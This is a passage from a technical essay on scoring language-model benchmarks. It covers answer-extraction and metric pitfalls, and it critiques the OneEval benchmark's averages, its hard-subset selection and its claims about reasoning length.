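The prompt should make clear which behaviour counts as correct. For the altered triple about *Pride and Prejudice*, the right answer depends on the instruction:

| Instruction | Right answer to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" |
|---|---|
| Use only the triples, even if they seem wrong. | Charlotte Brontë |
| Ignore the triples and answer from your own knowledge. | Jane Austen |
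| Use the triples, but point out anything that conflicts with what you know. | The triples give Charlotte Brontë, but the author was Jane Austen. |

The first instruction suits a test of reading. It should also specify what the model should reply if the triples do not contain the answer. The third instruction suits a test of whether models detect misinformation. Sun and colleagues include a similar task in which the model has to give both views.

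It also helps to include both the source's answer and the remembered answer in the answer key. A scorer can then count how often a model followed the source, its memory or neither. On KCQAD, this would distinguish a model that followed the false document from one that misread it.

Designers should give the model the same instruction about using its own knowledge for every kind of source. Only some of the prompts printed in the OneEval paper invite the model to use its own knowledge, so a difference between scores for text and graphs could come partly from the instructions.

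## Scoring text, true/false, triple and code answers

A model's response is usually longer than its answer, so a scoring program has to find the answer in the response, then compare it with the reference answer. Either step can mark a response wrong even when the model read its source correctly.

### Seven types of answer

The right comparison depends on the type of answer:

| Answer | Usual metric | Guesser's score | Correct answer that may fail |
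|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Accuracy | 25% with four options | "(B)" when the program looks for "B." |
| True or false | Accuracy or F1 | 50% if both are equally common | "Not false" when the program looks for "false" |
| Short text | Exact match or word F1 | Near 0, or 5% when picking from 20 names in the prompt | "2016" when the reference is "2016/1/1" |
| List | Set F1 | Low, but above 0 for listing everything | Names joined by "and" when the program splits at commas |
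| Triple | Set F1 | Near 0, unless "none" is often right | The right fact with a name in another form |
| Code | ISM@1 or tests passed | Near 0 for tests, higher for ISM@1 | Working code with a different variable name |
| Answer set | Exact match | Near 0 | A valid set that is not in the key |

A score of 40% therefore means different things for different types. A common correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

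corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

When corrected for guessing, 40% accuracy on four-option questions becomes 0.20, because (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. On short-text questions, where guessing rarely works, the same accuracy stays close to 0.40. The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, but models often rule out some options first or refuse to choose.

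A program that scores true-or-false answers by searching the response for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect". The same can happen in Chinese, where a common way of writing "incorrect" contains the word for "correct". OneEval's ChineseLawFact prompt asks for a detailed explanation before the verdict, so both words may well appear in the response, and the program should read only the verdict.

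### Short text

Exact match compares the model's answer *a* with the reference answer *r*:

exact match = 1 if a = r, otherwise 0

Most scoring programs first remove differences that don't affect whether an answer is correct. Canedo's program ignores capital letters and articles such as "the", converts dates to one format, and accepts alternative names from a prepared list.

Word F1 gives partial credit. If *a* and *r* have *m* words in common, then:

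word F1 = 2m / (number of words in a + number of words in r)

This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). Suppose that the reference is "Quillmere Press":

| Model's answer | Exact match | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quillmere Press | 1 | 1.00 |
| It was Quillmere Press | 0 | 0.67 |
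| Not Quillmere Press | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ostrel Press | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact match marks the second answer wrong even though it is correct. Word F1 gives that answer some credit, but gives more to the denial in the third row because the denial is shorter. It also gives half credit for naming the wrong firm. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the score also depends on whether the program counts characters or first splits the text into words.

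A badly written reference can make scoring unreliable even when the comparison method is sound. The AffairQA question printed in OneEval asks for the year the forest park in Yongkang was built, but the reference is "2016/1/1". A model that answers "2016" would answer the question but fail exact match. Chen and colleagues report accuracy for AffairQA without explaining how they compare answers. Fifteen of the 16 models scored between 38.5% and 47%, with small and large models close together. References that no sensible answer matches could explain this narrow range, but so could missing evidence.

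### Lists

For a list, the program compares whole answers instead of words. If M is the set of answers from the model and R is the set of reference answers, then:

set F1 = 2 × |M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

The top counts the answers that are in both sets, and doubles it. Suppose the reference answers are A, B and C, and the model gives A, B, D and E:

- **Precision:** two of the model's four answers are right, so 2/4 = 0.50.
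- **Recall:** the model found two of the three reference answers, so 2/3 = 0.67.
- **Set F1:** 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57.
- **Exact match:** 0, because the two sets differ.

A model can raise its recall by listing every name in the prompt. If the prompt contains 20 names and three are right, listing all 20 gives a set F1 of 0.26 without identifying which are right.

To match entries, Canedo's program pairs each of the model's answers with at most one reference answer, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total score. The order of the list therefore doesn't affect the score, and an answer worded slightly differently from the reference still earns partial credit.

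Before scoring a response, the program has to split it into separate answers. Several OneEval prompts ask for commas between answers, which causes trouble when a name contains a comma. PharmKGQA's question about 1,25-dihydroxycholecalciferol writes the name with a space in place of the comma. If that name were an answer and a model used the normal spelling, a program that splits at commas would count two wrong answers. Asking for one answer per line would avoid this.

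### Triples

A triple has three parts, so a designer has to choose between scoring it whole and scoring its parts. Suppose that the reference is `(The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Quillmere Press)` and the model reverses the subject and object:

```
(Quillmere Press, publisher, The Brindle Atlas)
```

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole triple must match | 0 |
| Each part must match in its own position | 1/3, for the relation |
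| Each part may match in any position | 3/3 |

The reversed triple means that the novel published the firm, so it clearly should not get full credit. Scoring by position can also be too generous. If the question is who published the book, `(The Brindle Atlas, publisher, Ostrel House)` would earn two thirds of the credit for repeating the question.

Whole-triple scoring is usually the best choice, but the answer key should accept a triple in either order when its relation works in both directions. For example, if one country shares a border with another, the reversed triple is equally true.

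### ReportFixer and the answer "none"

In ReportFixer, the model lists the triples that disagree with a financial report, or answers "none". Chen and colleagues score the answers by F1, which is undefined when the correct and predicted sets are both empty, because the formula becomes 0/0. A designer therefore needs a separate rule for these items, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the score.

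In a hypothetical test of ten items, six contain one wrong triple each, and the right answer to the other four is "none". One model always answers "none". A second model finds all six wrong triples but also wrongly flags one triple in each of the other four.

| Rule for the "none" items | Always "none" | Finds all six, with four false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 for "none" and 0 for anything else, then average over the items | 0.40 | 0.60 |
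| Leave these items out | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pool the triples from all ten items and compute one F1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first rule rewards a model that never reads the report. Leaving out the items without a conflict hides every false alarm, which would matter to an accountant who has to check each one. Pooling counts false alarms but gives no credit for a correct "none". Reporting both F1 on the items with a conflict and the share of the other items correctly answered with "none" would be clearest. Here the first model would get an F1 of 0 and a share of 100%, and the second an F1 of 1.00 and a share of 0%.

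Chen and colleagues do not say which rule they used or how many of the 200 items have "none" as the answer. The published scores range from 2.2% for Hunyuan-turbo to 77.8% for Grok 3. Many are not multiples of 0.5%, so the scoring includes some partial credit. Marking each item only as right or wrong would produce only multiples of 0.5%.

A model could also lose credit because of the required format. The triples must be separated by commas, but each triple also contains commas. The printed triples consist of a year, a measure and a value, with the district's name as a heading above them. A model might reasonably add the district to each triple and leave out the year. Hunyuan-turbo scored highest of any model on ChineseLawFact, at 83.9%, so a format problem may explain its 2.2% here.

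### Code

The most direct way to score code is to run it against tests. Wu and colleagues did this for part of VersiCode, with four or five tests for each of 119 programming tasks. Doing the same for the whole dataset would require a working environment for each of more than 2,000 library versions, so they also used metrics that compare the text of the code with a reference.

OneEval uses one of these, ISM@1, for its VersiCode items. ISM stands for identifier sequence match, and an identifier is a name in the code, such as that of a variable or function. Wu and colleagues define ISM as a measure of how closely generated code matches the reference, averaged over the lines when there are several. They take the metric from Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who give the exact rule in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*:

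ISM = matching identifiers before the first difference / identifiers in the reference

A score marked "@k" estimates the best result a model would get in k attempts, so "@1" is the average score over all attempts. Wu and colleagues generated six attempts per item.

Suppose that the reference is `place = atlas.publisher.city`, which has four identifiers:

| Model's line | Matching identifiers | ISM | Gives the right city |
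|---|---|---|---|
| `place = atlas.publisher.city` | 4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| `place = atlas.publisher.name` | 3 | 0.75 | No |
| `answer = atlas.publisher.city` | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The last line works but scores nothing, because its first identifier differs from the reference. The item printed in OneEval, about splitting a list between two processes, has the same weakness. Six lines of its reference code contain identifiers, and three of them begin with a variable called `state`. A model that wrote the same program but called the variable `shared` would get full credit for three of the six lines and none for the rest, or about 0.50 overall.

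ISM@1 can also rank models in the wrong order. These are the results from Wu and colleagues for gaps of several lines, when the prompt included the import statements and the version:

| Model | Passed the tests (%) | ISM@1 (%) | CDC@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9 | 78.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.4 | 79.1 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 76.7 | 31.7 |

GPT-4o passed the tests most often but had the lowest ISM@1. The ISM@1 scores are far higher than the pass rates, probably because ISM@1 averages over lines. A program with nine correct lines and one wrong line can score 0.90 and still fail every test.

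The last column is Critical Diff Check, a metric that Wu and colleagues designed. It requires the code to be valid Python and to contain the right function name, with the same number of arguments as the reference. If the reference uses a `with` statement or names its arguments, the model's code must do so too. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the metric's correlation with the pass rate was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for ISM@1. Most of the benefit comes from checking the function name. The correlation became negative without that check, but barely changed when any other single rule was removed. Critical Diff Check can still reject working code, for instance when a model passes an argument by position instead of by name.

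### Answer sets

The earlier pair of rules about `quillmere` and `ostrel` has two valid answer sets, so if the answer key lists only one, a model that gives the other would be marked wrong.

Ren and colleagues saved every answer set of each program in their benchmark, an average of 3.44 per program, and counted a match with any of them as correct. Under their rule, a response containing several answer sets is also correct if any one of them matches, so a model that gives several has several chances to be right. A test should ask for exactly one answer set and score only that one.

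Saving every answer set soon becomes impractical. A program with 20 independent pairs of rules like the one above has 2^20, or 1,048,576, answer sets. A checker can instead test whether the model's set meets the definition, either by applying the four steps described earlier or by giving the set to a solver along with the program.

OneEval's SymTex-ASC prompt includes a note that there may be several answer sets and an instruction to give one. Chen and colleagues define any valid set as correct, but they name only exact match as the metric and don't mention a checker or a list of alternatives. Exact match also requires a key without errors. One entry in the printed reference begins with `orangeP16` instead of `P16`, probably because part of a typesetting command for colour ended up in the text. If the scoring key had the same error, every correct answer to that item would be marked wrong.

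Set F1 would be more forgiving, but it would be too easy to score well on. On the printed item, a model that copied the 19 given facts and derived none of the 12 conclusions would score 0.76. Computing F1 over the conclusions alone would give that model a score of 0.

### Finding the answer in the response

Programs usually find an answer with a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that describes the text to look for. A pattern that is too narrow misses correct answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) audits the scoring programs of benchmarks that combine images and text. The program for one of these benchmarks, ScienceQA, looks for "The answer is X." with the option letter in place of X. A Llama model often put the letter in parentheses, which accounted for 460 of its 507 unreadable answers. The program replaced unreadable answers with random ones. Accepting both forms raised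 the model's score on the same responses from 0.448 to 0.743.

A pattern that is too broad finds answers that the model never gave. The program in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in turn and, if all five fail, takes the letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct". From "Option C is correct because...", it would take the "b" of "because". To guard against such errors, the study also has GPT-4o-mini extract the letter, and uses the pattern's result only when GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

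These failures affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a regex could not find an answer in models' responses to several multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the regex failed on 97.6% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and on almost none from the 9-billion-parameter version. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the failure rate ranged from 5.2% on one test to 47.4% on another. The difference between two models' scores may therefore come largely from how they write their answers.

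Designers also need a rule for responses with no readable answer, because leaving them out can inflate the score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so the model would get a perfect score if the other 998 did not count. Giving unreadable responses the worst possible value, instead of leaving them out, lowered some scores by up to 85.4 points.

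*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also excludes unreadable responses, on the grounds that the model failed and not the program. That seems to be a reason to count them as wrong. The effect is small here, because the program could read 98.7% of the 500 responses checked by hand.

OneEval may have left out a few responses too. MatTextQA has 210 items, but some of the reported scores are impossible with 210 items. Qwen2.5-7B's 37.50% would be 78 out of 208, and Llama 3.1 8B's 55.98% would be 117 out of 209. One or two missing items hardly change a score, but readers cannot tell whether more are missing from other datasets. The best policy is to count unreadable responses as wrong and report how many there were.

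### A result that changed sign

One setting in Canedo's scoring program determined whether models scored higher with his strict prompt, which limited them to the supplied facts, or with his permissive one.

The program first looked for a labelled answer line, which only the strict prompt required. If it found none, a fallback setting made it try to read the answer from the prose. This recovered 76 answers, all from the permissive prompt, which raised that prompt's F1 by 0.085 and left the strict prompt's unchanged.

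| Scoring program | Permissive F1 minus strict F1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the fallback rule | +0.045 | +0.007 to +0.075 |
| Without the fallback rule | −0.039 | −0.079 to −0.007 |

Both differences are statistically significant and come from the same responses. More questions would only make the two contradictory results more precise. For a valid comparison, Canedo proposes asking for the same output format in both prompts and checking that the program reads both kinds of response equally well.

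The two OpenAI models returned no visible text in 971 of the study's 30,841 trials because they used all 2,048 allowed tokens on reasoning before writing an answer. Canedo reran these trials with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Scoring the blank responses would have made the models seem unable to answer questions when they had only run out of tokens.

### The odd scores on BioTextQA

OneEval's BioTextQA has 210 questions with four options each. Chen and colleagues label the metric as F1, but every published score corresponds to a whole number of correct items, so it works as accuracy. Some of the scores are surprising, especially next to those on MatTextQA, which has the same design but covers materials science:

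| Model | BioTextQA (%) | MatTextQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6 | 71.4 |
| o4-mini | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| GLM4-9B | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8 | 50.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 answered only 71 questions correctly while GLM4-9B answered 170, even though DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and generally much more capable. Guessing would get about 52 right. Twelve of the 16 models scored higher on BioTextQA than on MatTextQA, but DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 17 to 22 points lower, which is hard to explain by a lack of biology knowledge or reading ability.

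A format failure could explain the low BioTextQA scores. The BioTextQA prompt calls for a letter between two markers and gives "A" as the example, but the printed reference is the letter followed by the full text of the option. If the scoring program required the full text, it would fail models that followed the instruction exactly. The MatTextQA prompt has "Your Answer" in place of the "A", which may have led more models to write out the whole option. A length limit could also have cut off DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, but this would not explain the score of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

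None of this proves that the scoring was at fault. Chen and colleagues write that they have released the models' outputs, so anyone could check by reading the 139 DeepSeek-R1 responses that did not get credit. If DeepSeek-R1 had matched GLM4-9B on this one dataset, its overall OneEval score would have risen from 47.2% to 51.5%, and it would have replaced Llama 4 Maverick, at 48.2%, as the top-ranked open model.

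### The case against exact match

In *Spaghetti*, Zhang, Semnani and colleagues (2024) measured how many correct answers exact match rejects. Their system, also called Spaghetti, answers questions from Wikipedia's text and tables and from Wikidata. With GPT-4, it scored 56.5% by exact match on the test set of CompMix, a mixed-source benchmark.

An expert then checked its answers to 100 other CompMix questions with the help of online sources. Exact match accepted 60 of these answers and the expert accepted 92. The 32 answers in dispute had these causes:

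| Why exact match rejected a good answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| The answer contained the reference along with other words | 7 |
| The answer had the same meaning in different words | 14 |
| The reference was wrong | 4 |
| The question was ambiguous and the answer fitted another reading | 7 |

A better comparison would fix the first 21 cases but not the last 11, which come from faults in the questions or the answer key.

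Exact match did not just lower all the scores by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues also scored several systems on 1,680 questions by exact match and by having GPT-4 judge whether each answer matched the reference. The expert checked the same 100 questions for every system:

| System | Exact match (%) | GPT-4 as judge (%) | Expert, 100 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 36.4 | 68.0 | 74 |
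| GPT-4 alone | 53.0 | 76.7 | 81 |
| Spaghetti with LLaMA-7B | 53.8 | 69.8 | 77 |
| Spaghetti with GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 76.9 | 84 |
| Spaghetti with GPT-4 | 57.3 | 80.8 | 92 |

Spaghetti scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4 by exact match. But the expert and the GPT-4 judge ranked all five systems in the same order, with the GPT-4 version first. Exact match penalized GPT-3.5 on its own the most, because its answers tend to be wordy.

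The expert's figures are less certain than they look. With 100 questions, the margin of error around 92% is about five points, and a checker who starts from a plausible answer and looks for support may be too lenient. The expert also judged whether answers were true, not whether they followed from the supplied material. When a test supplies the source material, the checker should judge answers against the material in the prompt.

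### Using a model as the judge

Newer evidence also favours model judges over fixed patterns (regexes). The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares both with human judgments and finds that the model judges consistently correlate with people above 96%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the regex ranked Gemma 3 27B above Qwen3 32B, while people and the model judge ranked them in the reverse order. The report attributes the regex's errors to small differences in formatting, such as bold type or a box around the answer, and argues that such differences should count only in tests of formatting.

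This evidence is strongest for short answers with a clear reference, where the judge mainly has to recognise the answer in another form. A high correlation does not rule out a judge that is slightly too lenient with every model. A judge that compares answers with a faulty key will also repeat the key's errors. GPT-4 judged 80.8% of Spaghetti's answers correct, which is close to the expert's count of 81 out of 100 before corrections for wrong references and ambiguous questions.

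In tests that supply a source, the judge may also grade answers by what it learned in training rather than by the source. If an altered triple gives Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the judge may mark "Charlotte Brontë" wrong because it learned that Jane Austen wrote the book. The judge should receive the reference answer and an instruction to decide only whether the two answers mean the same. Before relying on the judge, a designer should compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample from every tested model and every kind of source.

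Several answer types do not need a judge. A program can compare option letters and triples exactly if the prompt fixes the format, tests can check code, and a solver can check an answer set. A model may still help put a messy response into the required format, as long as it does not see the reference answer, since it might then correct the response instead of copying it.

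## What a lower score on graphs or logic than on text shows

Chen and colleagues conclude from OneEval that models do worse as the source becomes more structured, with the average score falling from 53% on text to 25% on logic. Even the best model, OpenAI's o3, scores only 32.2% on a subset of 1,285 hard items. They also conclude that longer reasoning lowers scores once it passes a moderate length.

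The models tested came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. For example, GPT-5.2's high score on Graphwalks would have been hard to predict from OneEval's graph results. The paper's appendix contains enough detail to check whether the scores supported the three conclusions at the time.

### Recomputing the averages

The appendix lists each model's score on each dataset. These are the averages for the models in the paper's own charts, 15 for the full set and 18 for the hard subset, next to the figures in the paper's text:

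| Source | Full set, stated (%) | Full set, recomputed (%) | Hard subset, stated (%) | Hard subset, recomputed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 53 | 58.7 | 23 | 23.0 |
| Code | not stated | 47.7 | not stated | 12.1 |
| Graphs | not stated | 29.4 | not stated | 12.9 |
| Logic | 25 | 25.2 | 14 | 26.1 |

On the full set, the gap between text and logic is wider than Chen and colleagues report. The text average is 58.9% when every item counts equally, instead of every dataset, so the weighting does not explain the 53% they report for text. On the hard subset, the order changes completely, and logic has the highest average of the four. The models did about as well on the "hard" logic items as on the full logic set.

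Chen and colleagues write that performance declines consistently as structure increases, in the order text, code, graphs, logic. Only two of the 15 models, GLM4-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, follow that order on the full set. Seven models score higher on code than on text. They also write that scores spread out more as structure increases, but the gap between the best and worst model is 20 points on text, 58 on code, 27 on graphs and 39 on logic.

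The paper also has smaller discrepancies. It gives GPT-4.1 an overall score of 58.1%, but the model's 11 dataset scores average 49.0%. For o4-mini, the figures are 53.1% and 50.5%. Grok 3's overall score of 51.0% does match its dataset average, and by these averages it would be the best model on the full set. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also each have the same score on KCQAD as on AttributionNLI (55.60% on both for GPT-4.1 and 41.20% on both for o4-mini), which looks like a copying error. If o4-mini's real score on AttributionNLI was about 70%, its overall score would be the published 53.1%.

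### What changes along with the source

Even if the averages are correct, a gap between text and logic scores could have many causes. The items come from different datasets and cover different subjects, partly in different languages. They also require different kinds of answer and are scored with different metrics. Each of these is a confound, a second difference between the two conditions that could explain the gap.

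Guessing is the easiest confound to estimate. Four of the five text datasets offer a fixed choice of answers, while a guesser would score almost nothing on most of the others. The last column below applies the correction for guessing described earlier, assuming that true and false are equally common in ChineseLawFact and that AttributionNLI's four labels are too:

| Source | Dataset | Average of 15 models (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
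|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BioTextQA | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Text | ChineseLawFact | 62.8 | 25.6 |
| Text | MatTextQA | 58.3 | 44.4 |
| Text | AttributionNLI | 52.8 | 37.1 |
| Text | KCQAD | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Code | VersiCode | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Graph | AffairQA | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Graph | ReportFixer | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Graph | PharmKGQA | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Graph | PeopleRelQA | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Logic | SymTex-ASC | 25.2 | 25.2 |

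The correction lowers the text average from 58.7% to 43.3%. ChineseLawFact, which has the second-highest raw average, ends up level with logic.

Fourteen of the 15 models score below 5% on PeopleRelQA, whose printed prompt lacks the evidence needed to answer the question. Excluding it raises the graph average from 29.4% to 38.4%. The gap between text and graphs, 29 points in the raw scores, is then about five points, and six of the 15 models do better on graphs than on text.

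That adjustment can be challenged. One faulty prompt does not prove that the other 199 are faulty, and dropping the lowest dataset after seeing the results always raises the average. If most PeopleRelQA prompts contain the evidence, its scores are strong evidence that these models were bad at following several links. ReportFixer's scores may also include lucky answers of "none", which would make the graph average too high. But a gap that depends this much on one questionable dataset is weak support for a general claim about graphs.

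The choice of metric also affects the order. VersiCode's 47.7% is an ISM@1 score, which can be far higher than the share of programs that pass tests. If OneEval had run the code, code might well have come last. An average over accuracy, F1, ISM@1 and exact match gives a point on each the same weight, though there is no reason to think they are equivalent. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which metric goes with which dataset, and one lists ISM@1, a metric for code, under the legal statements.

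### How much one logic dataset can show

The logic average has a different weakness in that it comes from a single dataset, SymTex-ASC. With 540 items, each model's score has a margin of error of at most about four points, but that margin covers only the choice of items within the dataset. A single dataset can't show how much the average depends on which dataset represents logic. The four graph datasets range from 2.5% to 41.9%, so a second logic dataset could easily have changed the average a lot.

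On similar programs, the models that Ren and colleagues tested wrote out a correct answer set 56.1% of the time when the program contained no negation of any kind, and 19.4% of the time otherwise. This 37-point difference is larger than OneEval's gap between text and logic, even though the task and scoring were the same for both groups of programs. The task matters about as much, since models scored much higher when they only had to label a single statement.

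Ren and colleagues also rewrote each program in plain English. Each rule became an if-then sentence, with "there is no evidence that" in place of `not`. If formal notation were the main obstacle, the English versions should have been much easier. These are the averages over 14 models:

| Task | Formal notation | English |
|---|---|---|
| Label one statement (F1) | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Judge a given answer set (F1) | 0.645 | 0.649 |
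| Write out an answer set (exact match) | 0.240 | 0.224 |

The averages barely change, but on the last task the scores of some models change a lot. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.817 to 0.297 with the English version, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.290 to 0.517. Ren and colleagues note that answers written in English are harder to match with the reference, which may account for some of these differences. Their results suggest that working out an answer set is hard for these models in either form.

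A score for "logic" also depends on which logical language the test designer chose. Ishay and Lee had models translate problems into the input language of a solver in which, unlike in answer set programming, new facts can never cancel an old conclusion. This approach did worse than answer set programming on problems with defaults and exceptions.

None of this rules out Chen and colleagues' interpretation. All 15 models score lower on logic than on text, and all but DeepSeek-V3 still do after the correction for guessing. Chen and colleagues point out that models learn mostly from ordinary text, which could plausibly explain why they read it better. So the order from text to logic may be real. But the evidence for it is that models scored lower on one set of answer set programs than on five sets of questions about text, and they would also do so if the programs simply required more reasoning.

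### How the hard subset was chosen

To build the hard subset, Chen and colleagues gave each item to K models and computed the share that failed:

H = (number of models that fail the item) / K

Items with a high H became candidates. Human experts then reviewed them over several rounds and prioritized those that require several steps of deduction, unstated knowledge or information from different sources.

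Every model scores 21 to 33 points lower overall on this subset than on the full set. Chen and colleagues take the drop as a sign of serious weaknesses in reasoning, but selecting items that models fail lowers those models' scores even if the items are no harder than the rest.

Suppose that 256 true-or-false items are all equally hard. Four models each answer 75% of them correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, the failures would fall like this:

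| Models that fail the item | Items |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| One | 108 |
| Two | 54 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four | 1 |

A designer who keeps only the items that at least three of the four models fail gets a "hard" subset of 13. The models got 12 of their 52 answers to these items right. That is an accuracy of 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, even though these items are no harder than the others. A fifth model with the same ability, which played no part in the selection, would still be expected to get 75%, or about ten of the 13.

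OneEval's hard true-or-false items look much like this. All 18 models score below 32% on hard ChineseLawFact, and Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 score 6.67%, or four out of 60. Random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a trillion attempts, so a lack of legal knowledge cannot explain it. The cause could be how the items were selected, misleading items or wrong answer keys.

Baichuan2-13B, an older model that appears only in the table of hard-subset scores, has the highest score on these items, at 40%. This would be expected if it was a weak model that was mostly guessing and was not used to select the items. But the paper does not list the K models used for selection, and the smaller Baichuan2-7B scored only 18%.

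In practice, models' errors are not independent. Some items really are harder, so a model that wasn't used to select them usually does worse on them too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that selecting items this way may overstate their difficulty for the model used to select them. The ranking of models also varied widely and at random as stronger models were used to select the items.

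Wrong answer keys make the problem worse, because they cause correct answers to be marked as mistakes. If 2% of ChineseLawFact's 800 labels were wrong, most of those 16 items could end up among the 60 hard ones. For this reason, *CoverBench* (2024), a test of claim checking, doesn't select items by whether models got them wrong. Its designers gave models each claim without the evidence needed to check it and also looked for items on which models disagreed, which requires no answer key. Scores on the resulting set were 3 to 7 points lower than on a random one. OneEval's expert review could have caught wrong keys, but Chen and colleagues describe the experts as judging the kind of reasoning required, not the key.

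There is still a good argument for selecting hard items. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, keeps the questions that current models miss most often because easy questions no longer separate the best models. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that this can remove questions testing skills that a task requires but the selecting model has already mastered. A hard subset can therefore be useful for comparing new models but a poor basis for claims about how well models reason in general.

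Two newer papers use other methods to obtain hard items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests models as judges of other models' answers, first collects the 245 items on which at least one of its seven judges was wrong. It calls this set biased by construction and adds a second, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro made the better answer slightly worse and the worse answer slightly more convincing. *MedPRMBench* (2026) selects 700 hard items on medical reasoning by a rule about the severity of errors. Selecting by a rule avoids the bias, but scores on those items fell by only 1.5 points on average, so it may not produce much harder items.

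### An apparent error in the hard scores

Some of OneEval's hard scores also seem to have the wrong divisor. PharmKGQA has 210 items in the full set, and a hard subset should have fewer. But the published percentages fit the same totals in both:

| Model | PharmKGQA, full set | PharmKGQA, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.33% = 69/201 | 15.42% = 31/201 |
| QwQ-32B | 45.67% = 95/208 | 21.63% = 45/208 |
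| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.04% = 73/187 | 17.65% = 33/187 |
| GPT-4o | 39.23% = 82/209 | 19.62% = 41/209 |

If each answer counts as right or wrong, a score of 15.42% requires at least 201 answers, and 21.63% requires at least 208. A hard subset that large would be nearly the whole dataset, so its scores could not be half those on the full set. The most likely explanation is that the program counted correct answers to the hard items but divided by the number of responses to all the items. If 100 of the items were hard, Llama 3.1 70B would have answered 31% of them correctly, close to its 34% on the full set.

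BioTextQA and MatTextQA follow the same pattern. On KCQAD, the divisor may differ between models. GPT-4o's hard score of 11.00% fits 55 out of 500, the size of the full dataset, while GPT-4.1's 51.46% fits 53 out of 103. If 103 is the real number of hard items, the two models did about equally well. Different divisors would not explain every KCQAD score, and the only way to confirm them is to check the released outputs. Until someone does, o3's 32.2% is not a reliable measure of how the best model did on hard items, and the ranking on the hard subset is also in doubt.

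### Whether longer reasoning lowers scores

For their third conclusion, Chen and colleagues plotted scores against each model's average output length and fitted a curve for the reasoning models. The curve peaks between 800 and 1,000 tokens, then falls steeply, predicting scores below zero past 1,200 tokens.

No model can score below zero, so the curve describes the data badly at that end. OneEval includes only eight reasoning models, so if each point is one model, one or two could determine where the curve bends. The paper also does not explain whether the length includes reasoning that developers hide from users.

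A better curve would not establish the cause either. Models that write more also differ in size, training and answer format. A model also tends to write more when a question is hard for it, so longer outputs would be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on answer set programs, where, among models of similar size, those that wrote more scored higher. This also compares different models, so it has the same weakness.

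Other research supports part of Chen and colleagues' view. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy often rises and then falls as answers get longer, and that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% at its peak and 44.4% in the group with the longest answers. For a Qwen3 model built for reasoning, accuracy in the longest group was only a few points below its peak. The paper interprets an unusually long answer from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling.

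Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this and found that reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model could solve some of the time, and made little difference on easy questions or the hardest ones. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in the model's correct answers, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was longer or shorter than that. This is better evidence that reasoning can run too long, but the model still determined the length. An experiment would have to set the length, for example by giving one model several token limits on the same OneEval items.

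### Whether the scores measure separate skills

Chen and colleagues also asked whether models that do well on one kind of source do well on the others. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On the full set, logic had a correlation of 0.47 with text and 0.13 with code. They conclude that logic is largely separate from the other skills.

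With about 15 models, these correlations are very imprecise. Under a common approximation, artanh(ρ), where ρ is the correlation across n models, has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.29 for 15 models. Converting back to ρ gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.8 for logic and text, and −0.4 to 0.6 for logic and code. The true uncertainty is probably greater because several models come from the same family. The paper treats the fall in the correlation between text and logic to 0.09 on the hard subset as a real change, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

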